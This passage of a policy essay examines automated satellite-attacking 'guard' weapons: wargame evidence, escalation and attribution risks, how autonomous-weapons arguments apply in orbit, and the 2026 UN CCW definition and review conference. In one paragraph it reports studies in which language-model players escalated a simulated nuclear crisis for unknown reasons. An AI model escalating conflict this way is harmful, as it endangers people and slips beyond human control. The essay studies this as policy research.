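A missile-warning satellite is also much harder to replace than a drone. New Space Economy reports that in a University of North Dakota survey of 173 people, 59 per cent supported destroying at least one foreign satellite if an adversary destroyed an American intelligence satellite. Respondents face no consequences for their answers, so the survey is weaker evidence than the officers' decisions, but it suggests that an attack on a satellite won't necessarily be met with restraint just because the satellite has no crew.

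### What the wargames tested

None of the published wargames or experiments described here directly tests automated counterspace action. Some put people in charge of weapons in space, and others let machines make decisions in a conflict on Earth.

RAND, an American research institute, came closest to testing the speed argument. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. This is a worrying precedent for Golden Dome's adjustable automation, because a foreign government can't see a software setting and may not believe what it is told about one. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

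In January 2026, the Mitchell Institute ran the most recent space exercise with detailed public findings. Four regional teams responded to five stages of an imagined 180-day conflict, which began with a Chinese demonstration of satellite capture and ended with a nuclear explosion in low Earth orbit. One team never learned who was behind the attacks. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *How to Earn Space Superiority* (2026), the exercise found that leaders struggle to choose a proportionate response when they don't know who attacked, and that having few options could force them either to do nothing or to overreact. An automated guard also struggles to identify an attacker, and it usually has fewer options.

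Two experiments used language models as decision-makers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Those models were much weaker than current ones. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody yet knows why such players escalate. A guard satellite would probably run much narrower software than a language model.

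| Exercise | Set in space? | Who decided to use weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Four fictional countries, 2016 | Yes | People |
| Crisis over Taiwan, 2021 | Yes | People |
| 180-day conflict, 2026 | Yes | People |
| Crisis with autonomous weapons, 2020 | No | People and machines |
| Drone or crewed aircraft shot down | No | People |
| Fictional US-China crisis, 2024 | No | People, and separately language models |
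| Border dispute, 2026 | No | AI players |

Even a direct test would need many repetitions to produce an estimate of probability. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* describes an exercise on technology and crisis decisions that ran eight times with nearly 150 people, but its organisers didn't design it to produce replicable data. The armed forces may know more from their own wargames. Defense One reports that US Space Command held one in 2026 about a nuclear weapon in orbit but didn't disclose the findings, and that it planned another for June on manoeuvre warfare in orbit.

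### Giving people time

**Notification** is the easiest measure to adopt. OneWeb (2023) publishes its satellites' positions and the uncertainty in them, and shares its manoeuvre plans with other operators. A military could do the same for routine inspections without revealing what its satellites carry. It would lose some surprise, but harmless inspections would look less threatening.

**Hotlines** help only if someone answers and the caller knows what happened. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems, if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States has no equivalent agreement with China. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Even if a call were answered,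 a government whose automated guard had attacked without first reporting what it had detected might be unable to explain the attack.

The other side may not believe the explanation either. In the 2016 exercise, Yellow deliberately steered its two blinded satellites into two of Blue's, then publicly blamed Red. Independent tracking data would make such lies harder. In a different scenario, Red, whose telescope had a good view of the satellites, offered its data to both sides. Commercial tracking companies could do the same in a real crisis.

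**Agreed distances** face political resistance as well as the practical problems of warning zones. In Sokolski's game, China rejected such zones, arguing that nobody can own part of space, and said it would send satellites through them. A country can still limit its own behaviour. Breaking Defense reports that CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop exercise on encounters with Chinese uncrewed aircraft and vessels, and concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols even if China rejects or breaks them. One country's limits can work for the same reason as in the earlier example of the two guards, where a limit on either guard prevents the collision.

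**A promise to leave nuclear warning satellites alone** would address the most dangerous mistake. It would have to cover jamming and dazzling as well as destruction. Each country could program its guard satellites never to attack the satellites on an agreed list. American rules of engagement already direct commanders to avoid interfering with other countries' missile-warning satellites as far as practicable, so the United States could start by making that a public commitment. Outside trackers could check whether satellites kept their distance, though they would miss most cyberattacks.

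But the same satellites also help to intercept conventional missiles. A country firing such missiles would have a strong reason to break the promise, and its enemy would have an incentive to use the protected satellites even more for conventional operations. The promise would therefore be most reliable before fighting starts, which is also when an automated defence system is most likely to mistake a harmless approaching spacecraft for an attacker.

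## Do the arguments about autonomous weapons apply when the target is a satellite?

Governments and campaigners have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mostly with weapons on Earth in mind. The strongest moral objection, that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person, is much weaker when the target is a satellite with nobody aboard. The objections about accountability and predictability still apply, and are in some ways stronger in orbit. The main UN text concentrates on weapons that can kill, so it may not cover a weapon that can only attack uncrewed satellites.

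### A machine that decides to kill

In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for binding rules, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026)). The moral objection is about the dignity of the person under attack. A machine can't understand what it means to end a life, and its victim dies because sensor data matched a pattern.

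None of this applies to a satellite unless it carries a crew. Crewed spacecraft usually hold about ten people in total, all in low orbit. Their positions are public, so an engineer could easily program a weapon not to target them. Protecting them from debris is harder. In November 2021 a Russian missile test broke up a satellite, and the seven people on the International Space Station had to shelter in their docked capsules.

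People on the ground may die because a satellite stops working, but the machine hasn't selected them as targets. The better objection is that nobody considered the risk to them before the attack.

### Telling lawful targets from others

The hardest cases on land involve people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. An autonomous weapon in orbit never has to recognise a surrender, and it has a catalogue of most of the objects it might encounter.

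The same paper makes a distinction that matters more for satellites. Some objects are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others are military only because of their current use, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. An autonomous weapon is much more likely to attack the bus while it is carrying children than to misjudge whether a tank is military.

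An army's own reconnaissance satellite is like a tank, while a commercial satellite that sells pictures to an army is like a bus, because its status depends on who is using it. A sensor can identify the commercial satellite perfectly without showing who is buying its pictures today. Objects are therefore easier to identify in orbit, but their status is no easier to establish. Judging the intent behind a satellite's approach is probably harder than judging the intent behind an aircraft's.

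### Accountability

The accountability objection still applies, because blame for a machine's mistake is just as hard to assign when the target is a satellite. Massingham and Stephens point out that one published account of state responsibility describes the autonomous weapon itself as violating rights. That wording draws attention away from the person who decided to use the weapon.

Evidence of an unlawful attack is harder to get in orbit than on the ground. A strike on a village leaves bodies, wreckage and usually witnesses with phones, but the best records of an attack on a satellite may belong to the attacker. Even so, investigators can usually identify the responsible state more easily than the responsible programmer or commander.

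### Predictability

A satellite's surroundings are more orderly than a city, and engineers can calculate where most objects will be tomorrow. This makes the weapon's movements easier to predict, though its choices may not be.

The choices depend on rare encounters with spacecraft whose software is secret. The ICRC wants any future treaty to require tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". That is reasonable for a drone, which can fly over a test range a thousand times, but a guard satellite's owner could stage only a few close approaches a year without using up the fuel. The satellite may also serve for 15 years and meet types of spacecraft newer than its software. So the objection is at least as strong in orbit, especially for long missions.

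### Starting wars

Critics of autonomous weapons on Earth argue that leaders will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. That argument applies to attacks on satellites, but it has little to do with autonomy, because counterspace weapons already put almost none of the attacker's people at risk, whether a person or software starts the attack. It therefore applies to remotely controlled jammers too.

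Autonomy also creates the risk of an attack that no leader chose. That is a good reason to restrict automatic attacks even if no one is aboard the target.

### The arguments in favour

**Speed** is a weaker argument in orbit than its supporters usually suggest, except for boost-phase missile defence and projectiles fired from close range.

**Precision** is also a weaker argument for autonomy in orbit. On Earth, supporters hope that a machine will aim better than a frightened soldier and kill fewer bystanders. In orbit, computers do the aiming even when a person chooses the target and gives the order. Even a perfectly aimed ramming attack produces debris. Automatic control could help keep a laser below the power that damages a camera. That is a reason to automate the aim and the power setting, but a person could still choose the target.

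Another hope is that autonomous weapons will **reduce human casualties**, as when a robot clears a building in place of a soldier who might have died there. A satellite that picks its own targets replaces an operator in an office, who was in no danger from the approaching satellite. Attacking a satellite may also harm fewer people than bombing a staffed control station, but that is a reason to have counterspace weapons, which a human could operate, rather than to make them autonomous.

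The argument for **action when links fail** is the only one that gets stronger when applied to satellites. If a ground robot loses contact, its unit can sometimes retrieve it or put up another antenna. Nobody can do that for a satellite. But the argument mainly supports harmless actions, such as moving away or switching to a backup radio, because critics doubt that a guard can tell an attack from a fault by itself.

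| Argument | When the target is an uncrewed satellite |
|---|---|
| A machine shouldn't decide to kill | Much weaker |
| It can't tell lawful targets from others | Weaker for identity, as strong for legal status, probably stronger for intent |
| Nobody is accountable | Holds, and evidence is harder to get |
| It is unpredictable | Holds, and is stronger for long missions |
| It makes war easier to start | Holds, but partly applies to all counterspace weapons |
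| Machines are faster | Weaker, except against missiles and close-range shots |
| Machines are more precise | Much weaker |
| Fewer people die | Much weaker |
| Machines can act when links fail | Stronger, mainly for harmless actions |

### Is space the easy case?

An attack on a satellite can harm people on the ground, so the absence of people in space is not enough to make autonomous weapons acceptable there. Satellites help ships to navigate, relay distress calls and provide the precise time that telephone networks and power grids use.

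Suppose a communications satellite is the only link for emergency calls from a remote region, where people make 2,000 such calls a day, and one caller in 100 dies if the call doesn't get through. Jamming the satellite for ten minutes blocks about 14 calls, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.14. If a guard satellite rams the communications satellite and a replacement takes a week, the expected number is 140.

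The numbers are invented, and in practice the region should have a second link, which might cut the expected deaths almost to zero. Similarly, losing one of about 30 GPS satellites would hardly affect most users. But a weapon in orbit has no sensor that can measure how many people rely on its target or whether they have a backup, so somebody has to find that out beforehand and keep the information current.

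A satellite is more like an unstaffed power station than like the soldier in most debates about "killer robots". Attacking the power station kills nobody on site but may kill people in a hospital 100 km away, and few people would find it easy to defend a machine that chooses which power stations to attack. A jammer that disrupts one purely military satellite for ten minutes is much easier to defend, though it still needs a check that the satellite has no role in nuclear warning. It's reasonable to treat some attacks in space more leniently, but the reason should be that the likely harm is small and reversible.

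### Does the UN draft cover a weapon that hits only objects?

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but not lasers designed to blind cameras, so it already treats people and equipment differently.

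A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the convention for years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The draft added that a weapon used only to damage or destroy objects could still count. A guard satellite that chose and rammed intruders on its own would therefore fit the description.

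The group then changed the definition. The report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", but only if it can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the new text in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and calls the result a mixed success.

States had argued about this earlier the same week, according to transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force. Panama replied that "lethal" has no basis in the law of armed conflict, which also protects civilian objects and people from injury. New Zealand was wary of the addition and thought any such wording should refer to what a weapon can do, even if a particular use kills nobody.

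The final text is close to New Zealand's fallback. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted it that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the loss of life, and that the weapon's purpose or main function doesn't matter. The text therefore covers a weapon that can kill people even when its owner uses it against equipment, but seems to exclude one that can't kill anyone.

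This produces some odd results in orbit, all of them inferences from the wording:

- **A guard satellite that rams intruders in low orbit** is probably covered, because it could also hit a crewed space station. Programming it to avoid crewed spacecraft might not change this, since the text turns on capability.
- **The same guard in geostationary orbit** is probably not covered, because there is nobody there to hit.
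- **A space-based interceptor for missiles in the boost phase** is probably covered, because it could hit a rocket carrying astronauts.
- **A jammer or dazzling laser** is probably not covered, unless deaths on the ground from a lost service count as a result of the engagement. If they do, the definition could cover a great deal of ordinary electronic warfare, which seems unlikely to be what the negotiators meant.

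The definition also excludes some weapons when a person has chosen the targets. As the chair explained it, this exclusion makes much the same distinction as the Pentagon's directive, so it would apply to an attack on three named satellites but not to one on "anything that comes within 50 km".

Ireland called this exclusion a loophole, because an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. This concern is serious when the weapon is a satellite that might wait months before attacking. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

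Sari raises a problem that could matter even more for space. The earlier draft covered weapons and components that were "functionally integrated", but the new one requires only that they be "operating together". Sensors that merely feed a targeting network might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review them as such. Space operations depend on such networks, so a company's telescope that spots an approaching satellite could arguably become part of the weapon that attacks that satellite.

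Some of the safeguards also need adjusting for orbit. The December draft would have had states limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and those limits suit a guard satellite well. The draft also offered self-destruction as one way to stop a weapon. Self-destruction makes sense for a mine, but a satellite that blows itself up adds to the debris, so a system that permanently disables the weapon would be better.

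In the last week, the chair removed another provision, which appeared in the December version of that paragraph, against manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that couldn't comply with the law of armed conflict. He explained that some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. A rule about manufacture would be especially useful for satellites, because the factory is the last place where anyone can inspect or change the hardware.

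### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's report was supposed to prepare for a decision at the convention's review conference in Geneva. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the text good enough to start negotiations, although it thought the report didn't reflect all the progress states had made. By then more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's work, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

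Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 15 days of negotiations on autonomous weapons a year in 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted to finish in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft mandate was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about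 the result, but the mandate's wording supports the main point.

On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

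### Who wants what

JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons, and reportedly objected to the word "negotiate". Neither position distinguishes between people and satellites as targets.

**China** has taken a more ambiguous position. In a 2018 working paper it described the weapons of concern by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention during the whole task, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A ban on weapons with all five features would cover almost no real weapons. It would exclude a guard satellite that operators could stop, and a jammer, which lacks several of the features. Accounts of the November conference name Russia and the United States as the main obstacles,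 so China didn't have to show how much regulation it would accept.

The states seeking a treaty include the group of seven: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes these states as supporting or merely "open to" negotiating one. The campaign objected to the November decision mainly because it delays a ban on weapons that target people, which suggests that satellites are not the campaign's priority.

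Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus in September but opposes using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty. It also put on record its view that the text allows a machine to act within limits that a human authorised earlier, including to protect itself, without constant human control. On that reading, the text would permit most of what a guard satellite's owner might want.

The Red Cross wants two rules that the July draft lacked. One bans autonomous weapons that target people, which would not protect satellites. The other allows autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. This would be stricter than anything else in these talks, because it would forbid an autonomous weapon from attacking a commercial satellite even while an army was using it. The opposing side could still attack that satellite if the law of armed conflict allowed it, but a person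 would have to choose the target. The rule suits satellites well because a satellite's status can change from week to week, and people would decide those cases. It would apply only to weapons covered by the definition, so it might not cover a jammer.

### The UN's space arms talks

Separate UN talks on preventing an arms race in outer space have been going on since the 1980s and have produced two competing approaches.

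In 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty, revised in 2014, that would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against satellites while preserving the right of self-defence. The United States objected that nobody could verify the ban and that it left out ground-launched missiles. Both objections are fair, although they would also suit a country that wanted to avoid limits on its own weapons. The draft defines a space weapon by what it was built or converted to do, so the definition applies whether a person or a program decides to fire.

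Britain and other Western countries have instead promoted rules of behaviour, such as giving notice before approaching another country's satellite. A UN working group on this approach ended in 2023 without an agreed report. The General Assembly later combined the rival efforts into a single working group, due to run until 2028. Rules of behaviour apply equally to automatic and human-controlled satellites, but they don't settle how much a machine may decide.

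Both approaches therefore largely leave aside the question of autonomy. A total ban on weapons in orbit would make that question less important there, but the United States has now acknowledged having such weapons, and China has reportedly fired one. The ban would also not cover automatic jammers on the ground unless using them counted as force.

### Pledges on testing and military AI

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites. More than 30 other countries have made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make it. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

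The pledge doesn't cover owning such missiles, using them in a war, or testing a weapon based in orbit, and it doesn't address who decides to fire. A country that has made the pledge can develop a fully automatic guard satellite, and could even test it by ramming a target, without breaking it. The pledge still reduces one source of debris, which was its purpose.

The United States also launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It calls on states to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems properly, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers military AI in general, whether or not it can kill, so it fits satellites better than the UN draft does.

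The 2023 declaration was never binding, and its main sponsor, the United States, has since changed course. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign a statement on military AI at a summit in Spain. That June, President Trump's memorandum replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. It is unclear whether the United States still considers itself committed to the declaration. In practice, the declaration is now mostly a record of what a large group of states once thought they could agree on.

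### The gap between the two sets of talks

| Text | Covers attacks on uncrewed satellites? | Limits what a machine may decide? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Apparently only by weapons that could also kill | Yes | No |
| Russian and Chinese draft space treaty | Yes | No | Only if states adopt it |
| Missile test pledges | Only destructive tests of ground-launched missiles | No | No |
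| Political declaration, 2023 | Yes, if AI is involved | In general terms | No |

The talks on autonomous weapons may exclude a weapon that chooses its own targets but can disable only uncrewed satellites, because it can't kill. The space talks hardly deal with autonomy. Existing law still applies to any attack such a weapon makes, but neither process is drafting rules on how much human control it needs.

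The weapons convention applies to armed conflicts, so even a binding protocol might not cover a guard satellite that attacks a lost servicing craft in peacetime, when most alarms would be false.

The experts' supporting work has a similar gap. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes a field manual by UNIDIR that gives delegates realistic scenarios to work through. These are set in the air, on land and at sea, but not in orbit. Adding a few orbital scenarios would take little effort and quickly show delegates what the wording about loss of life leaves out.

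States could close the gap through either group. The experts could return to the December 2025 definition, which didn't require a weapon to be able to kill, but that would reopen an argument that South Korea and others have only just settled. The space group could ask governments to disclose which of their satellites may act automatically against others, and at roughly what distance. This looks easier because nobody would have to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon, and it would also apply in peacetime. Governments with secret weapons in orbit would probably resist it, though they might accept a narrower promise that no machine will attack a satellite used to warn of nuclear attack.
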